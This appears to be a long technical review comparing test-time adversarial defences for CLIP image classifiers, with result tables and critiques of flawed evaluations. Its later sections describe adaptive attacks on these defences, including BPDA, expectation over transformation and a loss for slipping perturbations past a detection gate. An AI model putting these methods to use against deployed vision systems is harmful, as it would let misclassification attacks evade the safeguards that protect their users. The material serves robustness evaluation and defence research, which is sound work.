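**Who ran the test.** The table shows R-TPT's robust accuracy (%) on ViT-B/32 in four papers.

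| Dataset | Sheng and colleagues: 100 steps, 4/255 | Kim and Um: 100 steps, 4/255 | *ATAC*: 10 steps, 4/255 | *Backdoor as Probe*: 10 steps, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 |
| Pets | 55.8 | 56.5 | 44.2 | 60.2 |
| Flowers102 | 37.6 | 39.0 | 32.5 | 35.2 |
| Cars | 28.4 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 28.1 |
| DTD | 29.1 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 32.6 |
| EuroSAT | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
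| Aircraft | 19.1 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 13.6 |

Kim and Um's rerun is within 1.6 points of the original on every dataset except Aircraft. The last column should have the highest scores because its attack is much weaker, but its Caltech101 score of 29.4% is less than half of the others. This score is probably an error, since the paper it comes from reports 80.9% for R-TPT on Caltech101 with ViT-B/16. Correcting it would raise R-TPT's average on ViT-B/32 over that paper's 16 datasets by about three points.

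### The Aircraft results in R-TPT's tables

In all of Sheng and colleagues' tables of specialised datasets, not just the one for ViT-B/16, every method's clean score on Aircraft equals its robust score. Undefended CLIP, for example, scores 15.7% on both measures with ResNet-50 and 30.0% on both with ViT-L/14.

Kim and Um repeated the ResNet-50 test for SS-TPT. Undefended CLIP again scored 15.7% on clean Aircraft images, but 0.0% on attacked ones. In Sheng and colleagues' results, even R-TPT scored the same on clean and attacked images (17.5%), although it makes random views of each image. Sheng and colleagues' program most likely loaded the unaltered Aircraft images in both runs, with the same random seed.

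The table gives the published robust average over eight datasets, followed by the average over the seven without Aircraft (%).

| Encoder and budget | Undefended CLIP | Plain averaging | MTA | R-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1/255 | 2.4 → 0.5 | 41.3 → 44.8 | 30.6 → 32.4 | 45.8 → 49.9 |
| ViT-B/16, 4/255 | 3.0 → 0.0 | 33.7 → 35.2 | 30.0 → 30.7 | 41.2 → 43.7 |
| ViT-L/14, 4/255 | 3.8 → 0.0 | 44.8 → 46.7 | 43.0 → 44.4 | 51.4 → 54.3 |

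Leaving out Aircraft doesn't change the ranking, and R-TPT's lead over plain averaging grows slightly. R-TPT's average rises because Aircraft is a hard dataset, where even the clean score is low. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* lists the same scores for R-TPT on ViT-L/14 as Sheng and colleagues on seven datasets, but 17.2% on Aircraft, where they had 31.7%. Correcting the Aircraft score to 17.2%, rather than leaving the dataset out, lowers the eight-dataset average from 51.4% to 49.6%.

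The flaw also affects the comparison with SS-TPT. The published ResNet-50 averages, 46.8% for SS-TPT and 45.8% for R-TPT, are not directly comparable, because Kim and Um's average for SS-TPT covers ten datasets, including two that Sheng and colleagues did not use for R-TPT. On the seven datasets that have sound figures in both papers, SS-TPT with 15 augmented views averages 49.6%, and R-TPT with 63 averages 49.9%. Kim and Um's rerun of R-TPT with 15 views averages 42.8%. SS-TPT's advantage is therefore that it needs fewer views.

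### Counterattacks and mean-shift averaging

Several defences tune no prompt at all. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed the test-time counterattack (TTC) that Malik and colleagues later combined with their drift gate. If $f(x)$ is the image feature, TTC looks for the perturbation

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

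TTC uses the same kind of gradient steps as PGD, but needs no label. The idea is that the attack has trapped the image in a bad region of feature space, and any large move is likely to get it out. TTC takes two steps by default, or five against strong attacks, on the images that its noise test selects.

On ViT-B/32, against a ten-step PGD attack, TTC raised average robust accuracy over 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2% at ε = 1/255. At 4/255, with five counterattack steps, it raised robust accuracy from 0.1% to 20.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8% in the first test and to 56.0% in the second. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by more than ten points even with two counterattack steps. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the best number of counterattack steps depends on the strength of the attack, which a defender usually doesn't know.

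Kim and Um's successor to TTC, multi-view guided adaptive counterattack (MAC), makes one slightly altered copy of the image and runs the counterattack on both, with a budget of 8/255 and four steps. It then scales each counterattack by a weight that depends on how far the view's feature moves under another slight alteration:

$$w_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{d_i - 0.7}{0.01}\right), \qquad d_i = \frac{\|f(T(v_i)) - f(v_i)\|}{\|f(v_i)\|}$$

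Here $v_i$ is the view, $T$ is a random alteration and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a temperature of 0.01, the weight rises sharply from 0.05 at $d_i = 0.67$ to 0.95 at $d_i = 0.73$. MAC averages the two views' similarity scores to get its prediction.

MTA, a 2024 method for clean images, combines the views' features by mean shift. Mean shift starts from one point and repeatedly moves it to a weighted average of nearby points until it settles where the features are densest.

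The table shows clean and robust accuracy (%) from Kim and Um's tests, under 100 PGD steps at ε = 4/255.

| Test | Undefended CLIP, clean | R-TPT | MTA | TTC | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ten specialised datasets | 58.9 | 59.3 / 37.5 | 60.1 / 25.8 | 56.6 / 6.8 | 58.7 / 45.2 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet and four variants | 50.6 | 53.8 / 30.5 | 54.5 / 18.1 | 45.5 / 4.6 | 50.1 / 38.3 |
| ViT-L/14, eight specialised datasets | 69.1 | 68.4 / 49.6 | 69.1 / 39.9 | 66.5 / 4.3 | 67.3 / 61.4 |

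MTA has the best or tied-best clean accuracy in every row, but it is less robust than R-TPT and, in Sheng and colleagues' tests, than plain averaging. Mean shift gives most of the weight to views near one point, which probably removes some of the views that would dilute the influence of the attacked original image.

TTC does much worse here than in the paper that introduced it. The attack uses ten times as many steps, but TTC's settings may also have contributed. Kim and Um ran every method with its default settings, which for TTC may have meant two counterattack steps instead of the recommended five.

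MAC's lead over R-TPT depends on its larger counterattack budget. On ViT-B/32, R-TPT's robust accuracy is 37.5%, while MAC's is 33.7% with a budget of 4/255 and 45.2% with 8/255. The larger budget is legitimate, because nobody needs to look at the counterattacked image. MAC's reliance on one type of alteration, a random rotation, shift and rescaling, is more worrying. When Kim and Um removed it, robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 6.0%. Without it, the features probably move too little to cross the 0.7 threshold, so MAC leaves the attacked image almost uncorrected.

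MAC also uses little compute. If a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, MAC needs about 11 image encodings per view, or 22 in total, and it never reruns the text encoder. By the same measure, R-TPT needs 115 on a dataset with 101 classes. Kim and Um measured 0.14 seconds per image for MAC and 6.73 for R-TPT, but they ran MAC in batches of 128 images and R-TPT one image at a time.

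### ATAC and the problem of scores above clean accuracy

ATAC (augmentation-based test-time adversarial correction) edits the image feature directly. It flips the image once and rotates it by ±15 and ±30 degrees, then measures how the feature changes from the original to each of the five copies. On attacked images these changes tend to point the same way, because every copy undoes part of the same perturbation. If their average agreement exceeds a threshold, ATAC moves the original feature seven times the mean change:

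$$f^* = f(x) + 7\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} f(x_i) - f(x)\right)$$

The published formula has the opposite sign, which would move the feature further from the copies. That does not fit the explanation in *ATAC*, so the sign is worth checking in the code.

Under ten PGD steps at ε = 4/255 on ViT-B/32, ATAC averaged 80.9% robust accuracy over 13 datasets, compared with 33.1% for R-TPT and 19.7% for TTC. In the same paper, ATAC took 18 milliseconds per image and R-TPT took 916. But ATAC's clean accuracy was only 60.2%, so it classified attacked images far better than clean ones. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, ATAC classified 65.6% of the attacked images correctly, while undefended CLIP classified 15.3% of the clean ones correctly.

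A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that, after the attack, the right class trails a wrong one by 0.10 in cosine similarity, and that it still trails by 0.04 on average in the altered copies. Averaging the views gives the wrong answer. But ATAC adds seven times the 0.06 recovered in the copies, or 0.42, so the right class ends up ahead by 0.32 (before rescaling the feature to length one, which does not change the ranking). The result does not depend on whether CLIP classified the clean picture correctly. The attacker used the true label to decide which class to suppress, and ATAC in effect recovers that label from the attack by looking for the class that gains most when the perturbation weakens.

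The ATAC team reached a similar explanation and tested it on six datasets with attacks that use less of the label's information:

| Attack | ATAC's robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard PGD, ε = 4/255 | 81.4 |
| PGD with a very large budget, ε = 127.5/255 | 88.7 |
| PGD that stops once the prediction is wrong | 54.1 |
| Attack that only moves the feature away from its original position | 37.5 |
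| PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class | 35.4 |

ATAC was more accurate against stronger perturbations because they carried a clearer signal. The paper notes that ATAC's lower scores, under attacks with a weaker signal, still match or beat the other defences' results under standard PGD. R-TPT averages 32.6% on the same six datasets, but the paper does not test it against the weaker-signal attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that ATAC is better. Attacks designed against ATAC reduce its accuracy much further.

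Robust accuracy above clean accuracy is a reason to distrust a result, even when the difference is small. With ViT-L/14, MAC scored 31.3% on attacked Aircraft images and 28.0% on clean ones. Kim and Um attribute this to the counterattack restoring damaged features. Information leaking from the attack is a more likely cause, since fully restoring the features would only bring accuracy back to its clean level.

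### The backdoor probe

In an ordinary backdoor attack, someone alters a model so that a hidden trigger produces an output of the attacker's choice. The defence in *Backdoor as Probe*, called BaP, uses the same mechanism as an alarm. The defender alters one weight matrix $W$ in the sixth layer of the image encoder:

$$W' = W + \frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|^2}$$

The vector $t$ is the trigger direction, estimated from the average change in the layer's activations between 1,000 clean ImageNet images and their attacked versions. The defender restricts it to directions along which clean images produce little activity. The output direction, $y$, comes from a phrase such as "a white teapot". Any input whose activations point along $t$ now also produces activity along $y$, and BaP flags the image if that activity exceeds a threshold. The phrase is arbitrary, since three others gave nearly the same accuracy.

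BaP corrects flagged images in three steps. The first two are counterattack steps with essentially the same objective as TTC, and the third moves the activations back towards the region of clean images. In the ablation over 16 datasets, this last step alone gave 22.3% robust accuracy, and adding the counterattack raised it to 52.3%. BaP is therefore similar to TTC with a better detector. It is only partly comparable with the prompt-tuning defences, because it changes CLIP's weights and needs attacked images in advance.

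In the paper's comparison with R-TPT, the more robust method depends on the encoder. The table shows robust accuracy (%) under ten PGD steps at ε = 1/255.

| Datasets and method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, R-TPT | 30.2 | 51.0 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet, BaP | 43.6 | 39.6 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10, R-TPT | 35.1 | 69.2 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-10, BaP | 63.1 | 59.1 | 53.7 |
| All 16 datasets, R-TPT | 37.6 | 51.2 | 60.4 |
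| All 16 datasets, BaP | 49.2 | 52.3 | 54.9 |

On ViT-L/14, R-TPT and BaP are level on ImageNet, but R-TPT is 28 points ahead on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. R-TPT gains more from a larger encoder, probably because a better encoder classifies crops more accurately. BaP's lead on ViT-B/32 is less certain because that column includes R-TPT's suspect Caltech101 result.

BaP is much faster than R-TPT on clean images, taking 3.75 milliseconds compared with 176. BaP sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of clean ImageNet scores, so about 5% of clean ImageNet images trigger the slower correction.

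### Test-time tuning on an adversarially trained encoder

A defender can also combine R-TPT with an encoder that someone has already hardened. TeCoA, a 2023 method, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images, pulling their features towards the text feature of the correct class. Sheng and colleagues applied several test-time methods to a TeCoA version of ViT-B/32 at ε = 4/255, averaging over eight datasets:

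| Method on the TeCoA encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 13.1 |
| TPT | 32.7 | 17.1 |
| MTA | 32.9 | 18.4 |
| Plain averaging | 28.9 | 19.8 |
| R-TPT | 30.9 | 21.7 |

R-TPT raised robust accuracy by 8.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. On the ordinary ViT-B/32, it raised robust accuracy from 2.3% to 36.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points.

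Sheng and colleagues give two reasons for the smaller gain. First, adversarial training lowers the encoder's clean accuracy, which is in effect a ceiling. Second, attacks computed on an adversarially trained encoder produce more difficult images. The figures support both reasons. Excluding Aircraft, the attack lowers accuracy by 63.0 points for ordinary CLIP but only 23.2 for the TeCoA encoder, so there is less to recover. R-TPT also recovers a smaller share of the loss with the TeCoA encoder, 42% compared with 62%.

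The second reason is probably the form of the perturbations. Ordinary CLIP reacts to fine pixel patterns that cropping and resizing easily disrupt. Adversarial training makes the encoder ignore many of these patterns, so the attacker has to find changes that survive more processing. Consistent with this, the original TPT gained 4.0 points on the TeCoA encoder but nothing on ordinary ViT-B/16 at the same budget. The attack evidently leaves the TeCoA encoder's features closer to the class boundary, where a small shift in the text features can still correct the prediction.

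Counterattacks also help less on hardened encoders. Xing and colleagues added TTC to three of them, TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE, and tested at ε = 1/255 on 16 datasets. PMG-AFT is a variant of TeCoA in which the original CLIP guides the training, and FARE is the label-free method from *Robust CLIP*.

| Encoder | Robust accuracy without TTC (%) | With TTC (%) | Clean accuracy with TTC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
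| TeCoA | 26.5 | 29.1 | 39.8 |
| PMG-AFT | 28.8 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| FARE | 20.0 | 33.9 | 49.9 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 2.7 | 39.2 | 59.8 |

Adversarial training makes the encoder less sensitive to pixel changes, including the defender's own, so a counterattack has less effect. FARE keeps more of CLIP's original sensitivity and benefits the most of the three.

In these tests, adding a test-time defence to ordinary CLIP gave better clean and robust accuracy than adding the same defence to a hardened encoder. The attacker did not take the test-time defence into account, and a hardened encoder helps least in that case. Sheng and colleagues report much higher robust accuracy for the same TeCoA encoder in a separate comparison, so the results also depend on the choice of attack.

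### Where prompt tuning leads

R-TPT's clearest advantage over defences that alter the image is its stability as the attack gets stronger. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on ViT-B/16, averaged over the Pets, Flowers102, Food101 and Cars results in *Backdoor as Probe*.

| Method | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 57.9 | 46.4 | 42.8 |
| BaP | 61.0 | 43.1 | 17.4 |
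| Low-pass filter (removes fine detail) | 32.6 | 11.3 | 8.2 |
| TTC | 25.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

BaP leads by three points under the weakest attack, and R-TPT leads by 25 points under the strongest. R-TPT also leads on scene recognition at 4/255, with 26.7% against BaP's 22.4% under PGD and 26.4% against 8.2% under AutoAttack. BaP leads on general objects, with 57.2% against R-TPT's 36.2% under PGD and 35.3% against 28.4% under AutoAttack.

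In Kim and Um's ViT-B/32 tests on ImageNet and its variants, prompt tuning also raises clean accuracy, by 3.2 points on average, while MAC and TTC lower it. MTA raises it by 3.9 points without tuning anything, but its robust accuracy is 12 points below R-TPT's. Of these four methods, only R-TPT improves both clean and robust accuracy and comes within eight points of the best robust accuracy.

The prompt update itself may contribute little to robustness. In the R-TPT ablation and in the tests by Malik and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues, it added little or nothing to robust accuracy once the defence averaged its views. R-TPT's reliability-weighted average with the original prompt is therefore worth trying first, since it avoids the computation needed for the update. If speed matters more and the attacker is unlikely to know about the defence, MAC has the better published scores on both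 ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14.

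## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most published robust accuracies for test-time prompt tuning come from attacks on the undefended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and searches for a perturbation that still causes misclassification after the cropping, the prompt update and the averaging.

Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on a defence's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find harmful perturbations that the first one missed. High accuracy can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack targeted the wrong system.

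### What the attacker may know

The table orders attackers by how much they know and places the published CLIP tests beside them.

| What the attacker has | Where the gradients come from | CLIP defences tested this way |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | CLIP with an ordinary template | R-TPT, SS-TPT (main tests), drift gating |
| CLIP and the defender's starting prompt | CLIP with that prompt, before the update | Possibly TAPT and TAME |
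| The whole procedure, but not its random draws | The views, the update and the final average | SS-TPT (one further test), ATAC |
| The whole procedure and a place in the batch | All of these, plus anything the images share | Poisoning tests cover other classifiers |

R-TPT and SS-TPT start from "a photo of a", which any attacker would guess, so knowing their starting prompt doesn't help the attacker. A wrong guess also makes little difference. Sheng and colleagues generated attacks on the DTD texture dataset with six different templates, including "a toy []" and "art of the []", and undefended CLIP failed whichever template they used. TAPT's starting prompt is harder to guess, and it matters more because its trained visual vectors change the attacker's gradients.

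Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, assume the attacker knows the classifier's weights, any auxiliary networks and the test-time optimisation, and lacks only the state of the random number generator. A defence has this protection only if it draws new random views for every query. Research code often fixes the random seed to make results repeatable, and an attacker with that code would know every view in advance.

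For defences that process images in batches, Croce and colleagues also consider an attacker who controls one or all of the images in a batch. With CLIP, this matters only if images share a prompt or a cache, which an attacker could then poison.

### Is it reasonable to assume a hidden defence?

Sheng and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that attackers rely on open-source models and do not know which algorithm the victim runs. Malik and colleagues give the same reason and note that the defences they compare all use this protocol. The assumption suits one real threat well, in which someone makes an image to fool CLIP in general and it happens to reach a defended service.

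Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows the system and lacks only its keys. R-TPT's only key is its random draws. Its code is public and it needs only CLIP and AugMix, so anyone who can attack CLIP can also run R-TPT and test an image against it before sending it. Sheng and colleagues point out that most users choose their CLIP model from a small set of open models. That makes the model easy to guess, and if one defence becomes popular, it will be easy to guess too.

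An attacker can also benefit from a rough guess about the defence. The DI attack isn't designed for any particular defence, but its random resizing favours perturbations that survive a change of scale. In *TAME*'s ViT-B/16 tests, DI was weaker than PGD against plain CLIP, which kept 7.1% accuracy under DI and 4.5% under PGD. DI was stronger against R-TPT, which kept 45.1% under DI and 48.9% under PGD. On ViT-B/32, however, R-TPT's accuracy was about a point higher under DI than under PGD.

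Malik and colleagues offer a further argument for their drift gate. They consider the assumption appropriate because the gate uses noise only to detect attacks and leaves the image itself unmodified. But a detector is also a target. An image that fools plain CLIP and passes the gate defeats the system, however good the defence behind the gate is. The attacker could search for one directly:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathcal{L}(x+\delta, y) - \lambda\,\big[d(x+\delta) - 0.85\big]_+$$

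Here $\mathcal{L}$ is plain CLIP's loss, $d$ is the drift under strong noise, 0.85 is the gate's threshold, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. Only an experiment can show whether such images exist within a perturbation budget of 4/255.

### One encoder, two robust accuracies

Sheng and colleagues report very different robust accuracies for two adversarially trained encoders that are almost certainly the same. In their comparison of test-time methods, a TeCoA version of ViT-B/32 alone averages 13.1% over eight datasets at ε = 4/255. In their comparison with training-time defences, a TeCoA encoder with the same architecture and budget averages 32.2%. On Pets, the figures are 15.8% and 63.7%. The weights are almost certainly the same because the clean accuracies match to the first decimal place on all eight datasets.

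The other rows of the second comparison suggest an explanation. The averages include the faulty Aircraft column, which does not affect the pattern.

| Defence on ViT-B/32 | Image encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | original CLIP | 57.4 | 2.3 |
| APT | original CLIP | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| TeCoA | retrained | 33.4 | 32.2 |
| FARE | retrained | 42.2 | 40.3 |
| APT on TeCoA | retrained | 40.2 | 38.9 |

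Systems that keep CLIP's original image encoder lose most of their accuracy, while systems with a retrained encoder lose one or two points. This pattern would make sense if Sheng and colleagues computed a single set of attacked images on plain CLIP and gave it to every system, but this is an inference that the published text does not confirm. The ResNet-50 results fit this explanation even better. The TeCoA encoder scores 37.1% on clean images and 37.0% on attacked ones, and adding APT gives 46.5% and 46.4%. These drops of 0.1 points are about a hundredth of the attack's usual effect, which is implausibly small for a perturbation aimed at those encoders.

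An independent test by Kim and Um of a TeCoA version of ViT-B/32 at the same budget supports the lower figure. On the seven datasets other than Aircraft that both teams used, the model averaged 15.0% in Kim and Um's test, 14.0% in the lower-scoring comparison by Sheng and colleagues, and 35.9% in the higher-scoring one.

A retrained encoder can withstand an attacker who has only plain CLIP simply because it differs from CLIP, even if it is not robust. The ranking of R-TPT (36.6%) against TeCoA (32.2%) and FARE (40.3%) therefore holds only for that attacker. Attacking TeCoA directly cuts its score by more than half, and the comparison does not show how R-TPT would score under a direct attack.

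### Which model TAPT and TAME were tested against

Wang and colleagues describe a white-box threat model for TAPT, in which the attacker knows the target model's architecture and parameters and perturbs the image before inference. *TAME* uses the same description. "White-box" usually means that the attacker knows everything, but here it may cover only CLIP. In both papers, the attack formula contains the image encoder and the label text but no defensive prompt. The formula for adversarial prompt training does include the prompts.

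The scores give another clue. This table shows average robust accuracy (%) on ViT-B/16 over the eleven datasets in *TAME*, at ε = 1/255.

| System | PGD, 100 steps | DI | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 4.5 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| APT prompt, frozen | 22.7 | 27.5 | 17.2 |
| TAME's starting mixture, frozen | 25.7 | 34.7 | 10.8 |
| R-TPT | 48.9 | 45.1 | 51.4 |
| TAPT | 48.1 | 50.1 | 53.8 |
| TAME | 51.6 | 50.9 | 54.1 |

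TAPT, R-TPT and TAME all do better against AutoAttack than against PGD, while every frozen system does worse. AutoAttack contains a refined version of PGD, so an attacker who ran it on the complete defence should do at least about as well as with PGD alone. The three defences' better results against AutoAttack therefore suggest that the attacker computed the adversarial images before the test-time update.

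AutoAttack kept its advantage in the frozen rows, which also suggests that the evaluation could attack CLIP with the trained prompts in place. The images for TAPT and TAME may come from that set-up or from plain CLIP, and we can't tell which from the scores. In either case, TAPT's gain over its frozen prompt combines the benefit of the update with the effect of a less direct attack, since the attacker targeted the frozen system directly but the adapting system only indirectly.

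### Why AutoAttack can transfer worse than PGD

AutoAttack measures whether a model can be fooled at all and does not maximise the margin by which it is fooled. Croce and colleagues identify two consequences of this for passing AutoAttack's images to a different system.

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if it finds no successful perturbation or if the model was already wrong. On a robust model, most of the returned images are therefore clean. One defence that Croce and colleagues studied adds a layer to an adversarially trained classifier with 53.9% robust accuracy. The defended classifier appeared to reach 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack. They then used APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and kept every perturbed image, including those that had not fooled the original classifier. The defended classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

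AutoAttack also isn't designed to raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer once it has found one. This matters more for plain CLIP, where almost every attack succeeds. Suppose the right class leads by 0.020 in cosine similarity on the clean image, and cropping removes 70% of the perturbation's effect. An attack that stops just past the boundary, with the right class 0.005 behind, shifts the lead by 0.025. The crop keeps 0.0075 of that shift, so the right class leads again by 0.0125. An attack that continues until the right class is 0.100 behind shifts the lead by 0.120. The crop keeps 0.036 of that shift, so the right class is still 0.016 behind.

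The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) shows the same weakness more clearly, because it searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. In Kim and Um's tests on Caltech101, plain ensembling scored 67.9% under seven PGD steps, 70.7% under AutoAttack and 77.0% under CW. Reporting a nominally stronger attack therefore adds little evidence when the attacker computes it on the wrong model.

### How to attack the whole procedure

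Let $a$ stand for the random draws that produce the views, $P^*$ for the prompt after the update and $F$ for the final weighted prediction. An attacker who knows the procedure but not the draws wants to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_a\big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\delta;\, a, P^*),\, y\big)\big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_a$ averages over the possible views. The prompt $P^*$ is itself a function of the image, so each pixel affects the loss in two ways:

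$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dx} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} + \left(\frac{\partial P^*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial P^*}$$

The term $\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x$ is the effect of the input on the loss through the image features, with the prompt held fixed. The other term is the effect through the prompt update. Computing it requires differentiating a gradient, which modern software can do.

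The optimiser causes a subtler problem. Let $g$ be the gradient of the tuning loss with respect to the prompt and $\gamma$ the learning rate. Adam's first step, leaving out weight decay, is

$$P^* = P_0 - \gamma\,\frac{g}{|g| + 10^{-8}}$$

For almost every entry, the fraction is +1 or −1. A tiny change in the image doesn't flip these signs, so the exact derivative of the tuned prompt with respect to the image is close to zero. A larger change could flip many of them, but the gradient doesn't reflect this. An attacker who differentiates through the code as written therefore learns almost nothing about the update. Researchers call such misleading derivatives obfuscated gradients.

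**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** is the standard way to attack a defence that contains a step that is hard to differentiate. The attacker runs the defence exactly in the forward pass but replaces that step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients. For Adam, the substitute could be the raw gradient $g$ or a smoothed sign function. The attacker can also treat the tuned prompt as a constant at each step, which drops the second term of the gradient. This probably weakens the attack on R-TPT only slightly, because tuning adds only 1.5 points to its robust accuracy once the reliability weights are in place.

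Reducing an image's number of colour levels has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can reasonably compute the gradient as if this step did nothing. Doing the same for a crop would assign the gradient to the wrong pixels, because a pixel in the enlarged crop shows a different part of the picture from the pixel at the same position in the original. Cropping and rotation use interpolation, which has an exact derivative, so the attacker does not need a substitute for them.

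**Expectation over transformation (EOT)** lets the attacker account for the defence's random views. At each step the attacker draws several sets of views, computes the gradient for each set and averages the gradients. Without this averaging, the perturbation fits one set of crops and may fail on the next. The noise in the average falls with the square root of the number of draws, so four times as many draws halve it.

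Averaging over views takes a lot of computation. An attack through R-TPT with 64 views, 100 steps and 10 draws per step requires 64,000 image encodings and as many backward passes, compared with 100 of each for a 100-step attack on plain CLIP. Evaluators can save time by testing a subset of images, as Croce and colleagues did with 1,000.

The equal-weight average of the views with the starting prompt is a simpler target that is also worth trying. Attacking it requires no second derivatives and no text-encoder passes once the class features are computed. This averaging accounts for 90% of R-TPT's gain on ResNet-50, so a perturbation that defeats it has a good chance of defeating the full defence.

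Three details affect how strong the attack is:

- The attacker should try a loss based on the margin between the right class and its strongest rival as well as cross-entropy. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a confident correct prediction makes the cross-entropy gradient so small that rounding can erase it.
- The attacker should add steps and random restarts until accuracy stops falling.
- The evaluator should choose between restarts on one set of random draws and score the result on new ones. Otherwise some images will count as successes only because the defence had an unlucky draw.

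### Nine earlier defences, measured again

Croce and colleagues tested nine test-time defences for ordinary image classifiers this way. They used CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, except for the defence that corrects activations, which was tested at 2/255. The last column shows the same classifier without its test-time defence.

| What the defence does | Inference time (plain model = 1) | Reported robust accuracy (%) | Re-measured (%) | Without the defence (%) |
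|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a layer with stable equilibrium points | 2 | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Corrects activations inside the network | 59 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Raises the loss for all classes at once | 46 | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Raises confidence in the model's own answer | 8 | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Makes augmented copies agree | 518 | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Purifies the image with one learned step | 4 | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
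| Purifies the image with an attack detector | 40 | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Reverses the attack with a contrastive loss | 407 | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Adds noise, then denoises and averages | 176 | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The 34.5% in the second row is from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test, whereas the paper that proposed the defence reported 50%. Across the nine defences, average robust accuracy falls from 59.9% to 37.5%. Four of them made an already robust classifier slightly weaker. The eight defences other than the one that adds noise and averages gained an average of half a point over the undefended classifiers.

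Several of these defences resemble parts of the CLIP methods. One corrects activations by adding offsets inside the network and optimising them for each image, much as TAPT optimises visual prompts. Its paper argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because the gradients of the optimisation were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues treated the optimised offsets as constants and differentiated only the last forward pass. Twenty PGD steps cut accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and APGD cut it to 5.6%.

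One defence optimises the image until two augmented copies of it give similar predictions, an aim close to that of a consistency term. Croce and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradients over all the intermediate images, which pushes each of them towards a wrong prediction, and accuracy dropped to 3.7%.

Entropy minimisation on a single view is close to raising the model's confidence in its own answer. Raising confidence only flattens the loss around the image, without changing which class ranks first, so attacks that rely on scores or gradients stall. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that sees only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% both with and without the defence. Entropy minimisation in R-TPT can do more, because all the views share one prompt and confident crops can change the answer for others. But the flattening could still mislead an attacker who uses cross-entropy.

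The defence most similar to view ensembling makes ten noisy copies of the image, denoises each with a second network and averages the class probabilities. The paper that proposed it had already tested it with BPDA and EOT, replacing the denoising network with the identity in the backward pass. Croce and colleagues noticed that the network was differentiable, so no substitute was necessary. With exact gradients and 200 random draws per step, accuracy fell from 69.7% to 33.7%. The poor approximation had made the earlier adaptive attack much weaker than it should have been. The remaining 33.7% is still far above the undefended classifier's 0.0%, so averaging over random copies may provide some real robustness.

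These results come from small images, a larger perturbation budget and classifiers other than CLIP, so the size of the drops does not carry over to the CLIP defences. However, most scores for the CLIP defences come from attacks on the undefended model, as in the evaluations that preceded those drops.

### SS-TPT's end-to-end attack

Kim and Um attacked SS-TPT's complete pipeline on two datasets, which goes further than the evaluations of R-TPT and TAPT. The attack maximises the cross-entropy of SS-TPT's final weighted prediction, uses BPDA for augmentations without a usable derivative, and averages over 10 random draws of 15 augmented views. The other settings match their ordinary PGD attack, with seven steps at ε = 1/255 on ResNet-50.

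The table compares robust accuracy (%) under ordinary PGD, DI and the end-to-end attack. DOC, a variant of the counterattack defence TTC, explores more directions.

| Defence | Caltech101: PGD | DI | End-to-end | DTD: PGD | DI | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensembling | 67.9 | 63.3 | 66.9 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| TTC | 47.4 | 42.0 | 54.5 | 15.2 | 14.1 | 15.8 |
| DOC | 46.7 | 41.8 | 57.9 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 17.3 |
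| R-TPT | 69.3 | 66.5 | 66.2 | 27.1 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| SS-TPT | 81.0 | 75.2 | 69.3 | 34.6 | 30.0 | 22.1 |

SS-TPT loses 11.7 points on Caltech101 and 12.5 on DTD, more than a third of its DTD score. Its lead over R-TPT shrinks from 11.7 to 3.1 points on Caltech101 and from 7.5 to 3.2 on DTD.

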